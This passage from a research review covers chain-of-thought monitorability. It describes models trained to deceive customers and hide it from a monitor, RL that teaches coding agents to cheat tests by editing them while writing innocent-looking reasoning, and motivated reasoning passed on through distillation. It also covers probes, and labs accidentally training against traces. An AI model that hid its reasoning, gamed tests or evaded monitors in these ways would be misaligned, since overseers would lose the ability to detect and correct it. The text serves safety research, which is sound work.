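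The monitor, Qwen3-32B, caught 39.5% of the false denials (about 94 of 238) and wrongly flagged 9.4% of all other runs (about 53). Its g-mean² was 0.395 × 0.906 ≈ 0.36, not far above the 0.25 expected from a coin flip.

The original model made only about three false denials, too few to provide a baseline for these detection rates. A better comparison is with a model that learned to conceal defects but never trained on documents about a monitor. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels, who designed the model organism, included such a control and found that adding the documents substantially reduced detection.

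The low recall also reflects the monitor's strict rule. The monitor had the customer's question and the trace, but not the final answer or the engineering data. It could flag a run only if the trace clearly showed that the model knew of a real defect and planned to deny it outright. In many of the published traces, the model instead treats the question as being about whether NovaTech has issued a public notice. In one, it mentions an internal report that confirms the fault, then concludes that the answer should be "no", which a person might find suspicious. A looser rule would probably catch more of these runs, but with more false alarms. A monitor with the data and the answer could spot the lie without reading the trace.

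### Motive or skill

The result is hard to interpret because the documents about the monitor gave the model both a reason to hide its reasoning and information about what to hide. The model may have been able to hide its reasoning all along but had no reason to, which would fit the "no motive" explanation. Or the description of what the monitor looks for may have helped it work out what to leave out. The first stage of training may also have contributed, since a model that has learned to deceive customers may be more willing to deceive a monitor.

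Researchers could separate these possibilities by training one model on documents that describe the monitor but mention no penalty, and another on documents that mention a penalty but not what triggers it. They could also test how well the model from the first stage keeps its plan out of the trace when asked to. If it did about as well as the final model, the later documents would have added only a motive for hiding the plan.

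The distinction may matter less to a developer worried about new training text, because real writing about AI often supplies both. Articles about monitoring tend to explain why developers want to catch misbehaviour and what they might do in response, such as retraining or withdrawing the model. But they make these points much less insistently than documents written for an experiment, and they rarely concern the particular job a model is doing.

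On either reading, GPT-OSS-120B learned to obfuscate without being fine-tuned on any examples of concealment. This is further evidence against the strong version of the scarcity hypothesis. It goes a little beyond the persona study, where hiding mostly meant omission, because the traces here often contained an innocent-looking reason for the answer, which is a mild form of disguise. But the model could reach its one-word answer without any written steps, so it didn't have to disguise reasoning that it needed to write out. A shortage of examples is most likely to matter when it does.

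The result also didn't carry over to the other two models the researchers tried. Qwen3-32B learned to deceive customers from the documents but not to obfuscate its reasoning, and Llama-70B didn't learn the deception. They may have lacked a skill that GPT-OSS-120B had, or the training may have suited them less well. Qwen3-32B's failure is more interesting because it had deception to hide and had trained on the same description of the monitor.

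### Traces as training text

Developers often improve a model by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher, usually a stronger one. The student's training text may then include a large number of the teacher's reasoning traces. Anyone can collect traces from open models, but the companies behind leading closed models usually withhold their models' traces.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) describes an organised attempt by outsiders, which began by early July, to extract protected reasoning from the company's models. OpenAI considers the attempt consistent with an effort to train other models. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) explains the company's defences. O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) summarises OpenAI's finding that student models trained on exact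 traces did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries. In OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate of attempts to extract earlier reasoning fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

These defences may slow the spread of whatever habits the strongest models' traces contain. O'Shei objects that they also make it harder for customers to notice when an agent is going wrong, because customers can't read its reasoning.

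The extra control that OpenAI attributes to model-generated data probably passes from a teacher model with good control to its student. When the teacher follows an instruction about its trace, it produces an example of control, and the student learns from that example as it would from any other text. Yong and colleagues' persona data, written by GPT-5.5, worked in much the same way.

Ordinary traces might have less effect. Most users give no instructions about a model's reasoning, so a student that imitates a single teacher may only swap one fixed style for another. A mixture of traces from many models would vary more and could weaken habits such as always starting with "Okay". If habit is what limits a model's control over its reasoning, the mixture might increase that control even if none of the teachers had much.

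A student can also pick up the tendency to give false reasons. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a teacher that had been through training to favour gambles over guaranteed payoffs, and that sometimes rationalised its choices when a rule required the guaranteed option. Such a trace is obfuscated, because it leaves out the real reason for the choice. The teacher and an ordinary version of the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, each produced three sets of training examples, and a separate student learned from each set:

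- dilemmas in which either choice was allowed
- dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option
- a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule

Students of the gambling teacher also learned to rationalise breaking the rule, and this could happen even when they were trained on dilemmas that had no rule to break. Koghuashvili found the same transfer of motivated reasoning in models from two other families, so the transfer didn't depend on the teacher and student being versions of one model.

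The students learned the habit through supervised fine-tuning alone, although the teacher had developed it through RL. If RL mostly strengthens what a model already does, it might need a very long run to find a skill that is rare in human text. But once one model has the skill, others can learn it directly from that model's traces. Developers who avoid training pressure that leads to obfuscation could still introduce it by training on traces from a model that was under that pressure. So far, the evidence covers only small models and a simple kind of rationalisation.

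A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs doesn't inherit all of the teacher's behavior. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. On a test with 76 matched pairs of questions, DeepSeek scored 45 points higher for censorship on topics sensitive in China than on comparable topics. Its students became better at financial reasoning but were no more censored than the American model they started from. The study comes from CTGT, a company that offers a model for finance and so has an interest in the result.

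The two results are compatible if a student mainly learns the behaviors its teacher shows in the training examples. A censored model has little to censor in a financial calculation, whereas the gambling teacher could gamble and explain itself in every dilemma. If so, traces from tasks where the teacher had something to hide are the most likely to pass on hidden reasoning, even if they make up a small share of the data.

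### Filtering the training text

Developers could try to keep both kinds of text out of the training data. Tice and colleagues filtered out writing about AI with a list of blocked terms. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, or 46.5 billion of 500 billion tokens, which they replaced by repeating other text. The model trained on the filtered text still had basic knowledge of AI, and it chose the bad action 14 to 18 percentage points less often.

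A filter for text about monitoring could be narrower, but it would have to be very thorough. Hu and colleagues got most of their effect from 59 million tokens, about 0.13% of the amount Tice and colleagues removed. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because Hu and colleagues' documents were concentrated and all concerned one subject, while the text a filter missed would be scattered through the whole corpus. Still, removing most of the documents may not be enough if the rest are vivid or appear near the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit.

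Filtering traces is harder because keywords don't help. A filter that looks for covert reasoning is itself a monitor, with the same weaknesses. If one in 10,000 traces contained hidden reasoning, and a filter performed as well as the monitor in the NovaTech experiment, then out of a million traces it would remove about 40 of the 100 with hidden reasoning and discard 94,000 without any. The 60 it missed would also be the best hidden, so they might be the most useful examples for a student model to learn from.

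Checking for bad behaviour instead of suspicious reasoning wouldn't solve this. In Koghuashvili's experiment, one set of examples contained no rule-breaking answers, so a filter that removed such answers would have kept the whole set. This kind of filter would also keep innocent examples of control, such as solutions written in the voice of Sherlock Holmes.

The safest option is to leave out the teacher's traces. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students only on a teacher's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. When the students could reason again, they reasoned in their own style but acted more like the teacher. The table shows the success rates on AppWorld, a test of agents that carry out everyday tasks through apps.

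| Student | Teacher | Before | Actions only | Actions and short summaries of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | 7% | 18% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | 12% | 25% | not given |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Luna | 7% | not given | 48% |

Developers could therefore get much of the benefit of distillation without copying a teacher's traces. But they would lose some performance, because the summaries nearly doubled the smaller student's score and OpenAI's results suggest that exact traces can be better still. A summary might also pass on a false reason if the teacher's trace contained one.

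Leaving out the teacher's traces removes demonstrations of obfuscation, but it has another possible drawback: it might produce some obfuscation itself. If a student learns what to do from the teacher but reasons in its own way, its trace may not explain why it acts as it does. It could learn to take a shortcut from the teacher's actions, then write a plausible account that never mentions the shortcut. A developer would need to measure monitorability before and after such training to see whether this happens.

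### Costs to research and knowledge

Not publishing text about monitoring would keep it out of models' training, but other researchers couldn't check whether a monitor works, and developers would repeat one another's mistakes. The forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a response to Hu and colleagues' findings, advises holding back ideas about AI threats that are very new, hard to think of or particularly catastrophic, and otherwise supports open sharing. Withholding details seems sensible when they describe a specific way of evading a monitor, but it makes less sense to withhold the fact that monitors exist, which a capable model could probably guess.

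If developers filter their own training text instead, people can still read the research. But a model that has learned little about monitoring would be less help to safety researchers, who increasingly use models in their work, and would give worse answers to ordinary questions about AI. It might also be a worse monitor, since training on some rationalisations may help a model recognise others.

Developers could train the monitor on all the text and filter only the training text of the model it monitors. They would then have to maintain two models and train the filtered one separately from an early stage. Filtering would also limit only what the model learns in training. An agent with web search can still look up a paper on monitoring, and a user or developer can mention the monitor in a prompt. Such a mention was enough to make OpenAI's agents write less reasoning.

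Adding text may be more practical than removing it. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced bad choices much more than filtering did, and doing both worked about as well as adding documents alone. The added documents lowered average scores across seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. Developers could add accounts of AI systems that reason openly while a monitor reads their traces. This might make a model less inclined to hide its reasoning, but it would not remove its ability to do so.

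## Reinforcement learning against a monitor

Reinforcement learning can affect how well a model hides its reasoning more directly than changes to its training text can. If a developer lowers the reward whenever a monitor flags a reasoning trace, training makes the traces the monitor doesn't flag more likely, including any that hide misbehaviour. A shortage of examples of hidden reasoning can slow this only if the model almost never hides anything successfully to begin with.

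### Two ways to earn the same reward

Suppose a model writes code and earns a reward of 1 if the code passes a set of tests. It can pass by solving the problem or by cheating, for example by changing a test so that any code passes. To discourage cheating, the developer also requires that a monitor reading the trace raise no alarm.

| What the model does | Reward for passing the tests | Reward for passing with no alarm |
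|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 1 | 1 |
| Solves the problem but sets off a false alarm | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats openly | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats, with nothing suspicious in the trace | 1 | 1 |

Training against a monitor removes the reward for open cheating, but honest work and hidden cheating receive the same reward. Which of the two becomes more common depends largely on which is easier for the model.

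Many RL methods compare several attempts at the same problem and strengthen those that earn more than the average reward. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at an easy problem, of which 14 are honest successes, one is a hidden cheat and one fails. The average reward is 15/16, so the hidden cheat exceeds it by only 0.06. On a problem so hard that the other 15 attempts all fail, the average is 1/16 and the hidden cheat exceeds it by 0.94. These methods therefore strengthen hidden cheating most on problems that the model can't yet solve.

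False alarms can also leave the monitor with less to read, because an honest model that loses reward for discussing the tests in its trace may learn to stop discussing them.

### How rare is too rare?

RL can strengthen hidden cheating only if the model sometimes does it. A small training run might have 1,000 steps with 64 attempts each, or 64,000 attempts. If the reasoning in one attempt out of 10,000 already hides a successful cheat, the run would contain about six such attempts even if training had no effect on the rate.

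| Starting rate of hidden cheats | Expected number in 64,000 attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 64 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.4 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.64 | 47% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.064 | 6% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.000064 | 0.006% |

The effect of six examples could get lost among thousands of other updates. But each example that RL strengthens makes others more likely, so the number can grow quickly once it starts to rise. If the rate were one in a billion, RL would almost certainly have no examples to strengthen.

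The larger the training run, the closer to zero the rate has to be. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* guesses that training for a recent OpenAI model might have involved ten trillion tokens. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that would be a billion attempts, and even a cheat with a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt would occur about once on average. If no hiding appears in a small experiment, that is therefore only weak evidence that none would appear in a run more than 15,000 times as large.

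Some measured rates are well above these levels. Haskins and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B deceived without being detected in 1.7% of cases before they trained it on documents about monitoring. At that rate, 64,000 attempts would contain over 1,000 examples of undetected deception. However, the task was easy without written reasoning, and training on the documents raised the rate less on a harder task that needed more of it.

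Anthropic measured something similar in Claude Mythos Preview with SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task alongside its main one. When the traces were long, the model completed the side task undetected about 3.8% of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models. The model had explicit instructions about the side task, so the figure doesn't measure how often it would hide anything unprompted. But an RL run starting from that rate would have plenty of examples to reinforce.

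Agents in *Noticing the Watcher* did much worse. They had a hidden side task, and a monitor blocked them when their reasoning looked suspicious. In up to 19% of episodes, the most capable agents became confident that someone was reading their reasoning. A few decided to keep the side task out of their traces, but all of them wrote openly about it in the next episode.

RL might still have something to strengthen despite these failures, because it requires only a successful cheat and a trace that happens not to mention it. A model that is very bad at following its own plan to keep a secret could still produce such traces without deciding to hide anything.

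### OpenAI's coding agents

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published in March 2025 by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, reported the first experiment to show RL against a monitor producing hidden cheating. The researchers began by monitoring the company's most advanced model during its training, without letting the monitor affect the reward. This was the run in which GPT-4o caught the model "fudging" a verification function.

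Two cheats had spread to nearly all the coding tasks in that run. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped tests. Both were easy to find afterwards with a text search, so the researchers could count how many instances the monitor had missed. GPT-4o caught 95% of them when it could read the trace as well as the model's actions, but only 60% from the actions alone. For the early exit, it caught 93% with the trace and 40% without it.

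The researchers then trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. The prompt included an instruction not to edit the tests, but the model was able to. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests after the model's edits but failed at least one of the original tests. GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it read only the trace.

When the reward depended only on the tests, the agent cheated more and more as training went on. It was very open about cheating, and by halfway through training the monitor caught almost every cheat.

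The researchers then trained a second agent that also had to avoid setting off the monitor. At first, it solved more problems honestly than the first agent did and cheated no more often. But with further training, the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero while the agent still cheated at a significant rate, though less than the first agent. In a typical trace, it considered a few strategies and named some files to look at, then edited a test so that it would pass trivially.

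A developer relying on the monitor would have seen the alarms disappear while the agent solved more problems. The researchers knew the agent was still cheating only because they had built tasks in which they could detect it without the monitor. They suggest that a developer with a separate way to detect cheating could stop training before the agent started hiding it, but nobody has one for most tasks.

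Baker and colleagues also used the monitor to filter finished work, without affecting training. The agent retried each problem until the monitor accepted an attempt, up to a limit of 32 attempts. Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts are honest solutions, 79% are open cheats and 1% are hidden cheats. A filter that removes all the open cheats leaves 20 honest solutions for each hidden cheat, so just under 5% of the accepted attempts are cheats. RL starts from the same mixture, but it can make either kind of accepted attempt more common, and hidden cheats may increase faster.

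The results followed this pattern. The share of accepted cheats grew quickly for the agent trained against the monitor, starting about a quarter of the way through training. It stayed low for the agent trained only on the tests, whose attempts were filtered by the monitor afterward. Filtering also had a drawback, because midway through training the monitor often rejected all 32 of that agent's attempts.

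Nobody gave the agent demonstrations of concealment, so this is good evidence that RL can teach a model to omit the reason for a cheat without them. Baker and colleagues didn't report how often the agent hid cheats before training. However, in the first experiment with the smaller model, the monitor's recall started lower and rose because the agent became more forthright. The agent had apparently left some of its early cheats unmentioned, and RL could have strengthened that behavior.

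The hiding was also easy, because changing a test takes little planning and the monitor could not see the agent's actions, which would have given it a much better chance of noticing the change. Baker and colleagues expected more complex cheats to be harder to hide because the agent might have to reason about them in writing. Their result therefore provides little evidence about whether RL could teach a model to disguise reasoning that it needs to write down.

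### The same result on small open models

Other researchers could not inspect OpenAI's model or repeat the training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ran similar experiments on open Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, using three tasks with different loopholes:

- short programming problems, in which the model saw two tests while a third stayed hidden
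- hard maths problems, with a checker that accepted any negative number
- translating mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean, with a reward for any translation that compiled, even an empty one

On the programming problems, rewarding the model for avoiding alarms reduced cheating for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. The model then began to fool the monitor and went back to cheating. On the other two tasks, cheating grew more slowly with the monitor in the reward than without it, but the model still learned to cheat and hide it. Some obfuscation appeared on these two tasks even when the monitor was not part of the reward.

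The obfuscated traces were easy to read. A second model rated the legibility of the final traces from 0 to 4, and the average was at least 3.95 on every task. A developer who checked only whether the reasoning was clear would have missed the obfuscation.

Anwar and colleagues made the cheats easier to find, though, which ensured that the model would try them. Before RL on the programming problems, they briefly fine-tuned the model on code that cheated the tests. For the maths problems, they put hints about the loophole in the prompt. As far as their description shows, they did not teach the model to write reasoning that looked innocent, so it probably learned to do that during RL. But fine-tuning on cheating code without any reasoning about cheating could have given the model a weak example of leaving such reasoning out.

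*Monitorability Is Trainable* gives figures for a model trained in the same way on 782 programming problems. The researchers tested it on 192 others, with four attempts at each. Of the 768 programs, 663, or 86.3%, passed the visible tests but failed the full set. The monitor flagged only 9 of these, for a recall of 1.4%. It also wrongly flagged 3 of the other 105 programs, or 2.9%, so the score is:

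g-mean² = 0.014 × 0.971 ≈ 0.013

The score is close to zero because the monitor cleared nearly everything.

The model was an extreme case, because the researchers trained three and kept the one that cheated most at the end of training. They wanted a bad starting point for an attempt at repair. The monitor was an untrained copy from the same family of small models, and it saw only the trace. The test for cheating also counts honest programs whose mistakes the two visible tests missed. Such mistakes can't explain most of the 86.3% rate, but they mean the true recall was probably slightly higher.

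Penalising the contents of a trace directly, without a monitor model, can also fail. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* found that penalising particular wording changed the wording but not the method behind it.

### Fooled monitor or empty trace?

A monitor might miss a cheat because it misreads the trace, or because the trace contains nothing that would give the cheat away. A better monitor could solve only the first problem. Anwar and colleagues put a limit on what any monitor could do:

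gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × I)

The gain is how much more accurate an ideal monitor becomes when it can read the trace as well as the prompt. I is the mutual information between the trace and whether the model cheats, given the prompt. It measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the cheating, in natural-log units. If I is 0.005, the trace can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If I is zero, reading the trace doesn't improve the monitor's accuracy.

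The limit doesn't predict how close to it a real monitor will get. A trace could contain a lot of information that the monitor can't interpret, or that it understands but judges badly. Anwar and colleagues expect bad judgement to be the more common problem with current models, which have little ability to reason in hidden codes.

The experiments estimated how much the trace revealed about the model's whole output, which is at least as much as it revealed about cheating. On the programming and maths tasks, this estimate fell along with the monitor's accuracy during training (Spearman correlations of 0.93 and 0.87). This suggests that the traces themselves were losing information, and that a better monitor would have recovered only part of what the first one missed. On the Lean task, the two were almost unrelated (−0.1).

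### Looking at activations

If the trace no longer shows that a model is cheating, a developer may still be able to detect the cheating from its activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means the model is probably cheating. Researchers choose the weights using examples already labelled as honest or cheating.

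*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 study from the machine learning conference ICML, also reproduced obfuscation on open models. It used programming problems with honest solutions and a second task, Largest Island, in which only cheating earned reward. After the models had learned to fool the monitor, linear probes on activations from the reasoning trace still had high recall. The study also found that activations during the reasoning had become decoupled from those during the answer.

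The probes' success suggests that a trace can look innocent while the model's internal state at that point already differs from its state during an honest attempt. But a probe could succeed even if the model has no secret plan. If the model cheats mainly on difficult problems, for example, a probe could do quite well by detecting difficulty. High recall is also hard to interpret without the false-positive rate.

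Probes seem to have a modest advantage in more ordinary settings. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tested how well monitors and a probe could predict, from part of a trace, whether a model's response to a harmful request would be safe. The model had not been trained to obfuscate. The figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe responses and the accuracy on unsafe ones, so guessing would score 50%.

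| Test | GPT-4.1-nano reading the trace | Qwen3.5-35B reading the trace | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% | 63.8% | 71.4% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% | 68.1% | 74.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

The probe beat the better monitor by 4 to 8 percentage points on each test. This may be partly because it learned from labelled examples. A developer looking for a kind of cheating that nobody has seen yet would have no such examples.

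Another approach is to probe the monitor's activations. *A False Average* (2026) tested this on cheating solutions whose original reasoning had been replaced with an innocent-looking account. It reports AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen cheating solution gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is guessing. The verdicts of two Qwen3 monitors had AUCs of 0.57 and 0.69, while probes on their activations had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98.

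The paper cautions against concluding that the monitors recognised the cheats but failed to report them because of the innocent accounts. When the smaller monitor was given only the actions, the probe's score fell to 0.78, so much of its advantage came from the text of the altered reasoning. The probe might have learned to recognise features of that text that have little to do with cheating. A check on the monitor's verdicts was also inconclusive. The monitor caught 20 of 21 disguised cheats that tampered with the grading code and none of the four that left it alone, but its verdict in those four may have been reasonable given what it was shown.

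Probes are also no safer than traces as a source of reward. If a developer penalised a model whenever a probe fired, training could favour activations that the probe doesn't recognise, just as it favours traces that a monitor doesn't flag.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Rewarding a model when the monitor is right differs from rewarding it when the monitor raises no alarm. An honest solution then earns reward if the monitor clears it, and a cheat earns reward only if the monitor catches it, so the model loses reward by hiding a cheat.

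*Reasoning under pressure* (MacDermott et al., 2025) tested how such incentives affect monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that the study's gains from directly rewarding the monitor's accuracy were limited and inconsistent, and that improvements from this kind of feedback can be specific to one monitor. The gains may have been limited because the monitor's verdict is either right or wrong, which gives the model little information about how to change its trace.

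Anwar and colleagues got better results when they added a reward for correct verdicts from the monitor to the rewards for the task and for avoiding alarms. On the programming and maths tasks, the monitor stayed accurate to the end of training. They treat this as a best case because it requires knowing, for every training example, whether the model cheated. A developer who knew that could penalise the cheating directly.

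Including a monitor in the reward therefore doesn't always lead to obfuscation. But if the model is rewarded whenever the monitor's verdict is correct, it earns as much for cheating openly and being caught as for solving the task honestly and being cleared. This reward protects the monitor's accuracy, but the developer needs something else to discourage cheating.

### Accidents in real training

Leading developers say they try not to train models against monitors that read their traces. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview says the company doesn't train against monitoring of traces or activations, with two exceptions. It had used filters with access to traces to select some of the older models' transcripts for supervised fine-tuning. Because of a technical error, the code that calculated rewards also had access to the model's trace in about 8% of RL episodes.

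The error affected training on office work, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases, the model that scored the answers could also read the trace. The same error had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected their ability to reason without a readable trace or to keep secrets.

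A reward process with access to the reasoning trace may not penalise what the trace contains. Reward code can ignore the trace entirely, and even a model that scores answers may give the trace little weight. But a scoring model will probably give a lower score to a trace that reveals a shortcut than to one that doesn't, and RL can build on a small average difference over many episodes.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases. One happened in the training of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to keep reasoning traces out of the reward. The other was an error in the training of Opus 4.6 that affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end.

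Redwood Research thinks the larger error should have been easy to find by checking 100 random inputs to the reward. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

The chance of catching an error that affects 0.01% of episodes is only about 1%. An automated test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes would do better. Redwood Research estimates that a process to catch most of these errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

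The same post praised OpenAI for seeming to have avoided the problem, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It built a system to detect when training had exposed reasoning traces to grading, searched its past training runs, and found several affected models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the training samples.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little harm. Access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its monitorability. In separate experiments, RL on larger numbers of affected samples didn't noticeably change the trace properties that OpenAI tested.

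Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. But it pointed out that these tests could all have missed a rare change. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected samples the model wrote that it wanted power, and that the grader gave only those samples a lower score. Those samples would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or 15 in a million. A run of a billion samples would then include 15,000 penalties for admitting to a dangerous goal. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its score on ordinary monitorability tests stayed the same.

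Redwood Research put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. It thought that even then the trace would probably reveal a harmful action, because the model would have learned only to leave out its goals. The larger loss would be of early evidence that something was wrong with the model.

Anthropic's report describes how training pressure on earlier models could also have affected Mythos Preview through its training text. Early in training, the model learned from transcripts by earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the first models in this chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

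There is little evidence so far that these accidents taught models sophisticated concealment. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model solved them just as well, so it was not relying on a hidden code in its exact wording. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he thinks this is mainly because training on outputs also affects the traces. He also expects training against traces mostly to change what a model tends to write, without making it better at solving problems covertly.

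Anthropic considered training Mythos Preview against a monitor to test how good the model could become at keeping secrets, but decided that a simple version of this training would make it unrealistically good. The company had seen feedback help the model evade its training monitor, which reliably detected about 90% of a set of realistic cheats in a test. When Mythos Preview rewrote detected cheats once, the monitor still rated all of them as severe. After the model rewrote them repeatedly with access to the monitor's reasoning, the monitor rated about 40% below severe.

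Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, returned to the subject. Mowshowitz's summary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes one section as being about exposing traces to grading pressure "quite a lot". Anthropic's report also argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, partly because they are bad at keeping things out of their traces. Exposing traces to reward could gradually weaken that argument.

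Keeping monitors out of the reward doesn't remove all the pressure either. OpenAI's researchers used their monitor's alarms about cheating during training to decide which faulty tasks to fix. Anthropic also acts on what its monitors find. If a task has two loopholes and the monitor catches only one, the developer closes that one, and the model can still earn reward from the other. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence that this was causing obfuscation, but they recognised that it selects very slightly for cheats the monitor misses. But leaving known faults in place would reward the model for cheating openly.

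## Training pressure that does not target the reasoning trace

Developers usually keep monitors' scores out of the reward so that a model doesn't learn to hide its reasoning. But they still reward answers that look good and sometimes penalise long responses. Both kinds of training can make a reasoning trace less informative, even when nobody grades the trace.

### From answers to traces

After OpenAI's experiment with coding agents, one proposal was to train models only against monitors that read their output, not their reasoning traces. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) showed that this can still produce obfuscated traces, through two mechanisms.

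Suppose a coding agent ends each job with a message to the user, and a monitor lowers the reward if the agent admits in the message that it skipped tests. The agent learns to leave such admissions out of its messages. But the same network writes the reasoning trace, so this training may make admissions less likely there too.

The other mechanism arises because the model writes the trace first, and the trace influences the message that follows. Suppose an agent always skips the tests. It admits this in its message 80% of the time when its trace mentions it, but only 20% of the time when its trace doesn't. If only messages without an admission are rewarded, the agent is rewarded after 20% of the traces that mention skipping the tests and 80% of those that don't. RL therefore makes the agent less likely to mention it in the trace, even though the reward doesn't depend directly on the trace.

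In a simplified version of RL, where each kind of trace becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the odds of a silent trace would quadruple with every round. If 1% of traces were silent at the start, their share would be 3.9% after one round, 14% after two, 39% after three and 72% after four. Real training is slower and noisier, and an agent that can also earn reward by running the tests may learn to do that instead.

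*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes similar effects as "feedback spillover", a term it takes from Marks and colleagues. A model that loses reward for mentioning cheating in its output may stop discussing cheating in its trace but continue to cheat. According to the paper, it is unclear whether this indirect pressure could also lead a model to reason in a code.

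These mechanisms are a problem for the scarcity hypothesis, which assumes that RL has little to strengthen when a model almost never hides its reasoning. Training can teach a model to leave awkward facts out of its answers, and this habit can carry over to the trace because the same network writes both. The model may therefore not need to produce a hidden cheat by chance first. However, both mechanisms mainly explain omission, not how a model could disguise steps it has to write down.

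### What hiding the trace from the reward achieves

Keeping the trace out of the reward seems to help. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small training run in which the reward process could see the traces, and the share of cheats that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward process could not see the traces, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start.

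That is good evidence that direct pressure caused much of the silence in the first run. It is weaker evidence that training on outputs is harmless, because a grader that only checks whether a solution works may not penalise one that looks suspicious. Silent cheating could also have risen while the rate of mentions stayed constant, if the model cheated more often overall.

Drori and colleagues also introduced two mitigations that, compared with ordinary training, can improve either monitorability or task performance without reducing the other.

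A developer could intervene against either mechanism. Using separate model weights for the trace and the answer, as Puerto and colleagues did for privacy, would make it harder for habits learned in answers to reach the trace. Another option is to apply the penalty for a bad-looking answer only to the answer's words. If an attempt earns 1 for solving the task and loses 0.8 for its message, training could use 0.2 for the message and the full 1 for the trace. A silent trace would then gain nothing from leading to a safer-looking message. Neither change addresses both mechanisms, because a silent trace can still share in the reward when the weights are separate, and the same network still writes both texts when the reward is split.

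Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) found that obfuscation learned in this way can generalise to tasks the model didn't train on. *Monitorability Is Trainable* lists this result among the ways training reduces monitorability. A developer who checked traces only on the tasks with a penalised output could therefore miss obfuscation on other tasks. The finding also weakens the protection that a scarcity of examples could offer, since a model would not need separate examples of hiding for every kind of task.

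How far the habit spreads probably varies. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, extra documents about badly behaved AI affected only the situations they described. But output supervision is much broader, because developers train assistants to give acceptable answers on almost every subject.

### Rewarding short responses

Rewarding only correct answers puts no pressure on a model to keep its trace complete. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model can earn this reward without writing reasoning that a reader can check or that the answer depends on. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning made traces more likely to contain concrete intermediate steps and explicit calculations.

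Length penalties add a reason to leave things out. Long traces are expensive to produce, so developers may reward models for solving the same problems in fewer words. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tested the effect on GPT-OSS-120B, using difficult science questions from the GPQA collection. The model answered each question several times, and if every answer was correct, the longer responses lost some of their reward:

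reward = 1 − (length − median length) ÷ (longest length − median length)

The length penalty applies only to responses longer than the median. If the median response to a question is 600 tokens long and the longest is 1,000, a response of up to 600 tokens earns the full 1, one of 800 earns 0.5, and the longest earns 0. The penalty counts the tokens in the trace and the answer together, regardless of what either contains. As responses get shorter, the median falls too, so the pressure to shorten them continues.

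The training was brief. With two questions per step and eight responses to each, 200 steps would come to only 3,200 responses. Yet by the end, the median trace on GPQA questions had shrunk to 230 tokens, about a third of its original length.

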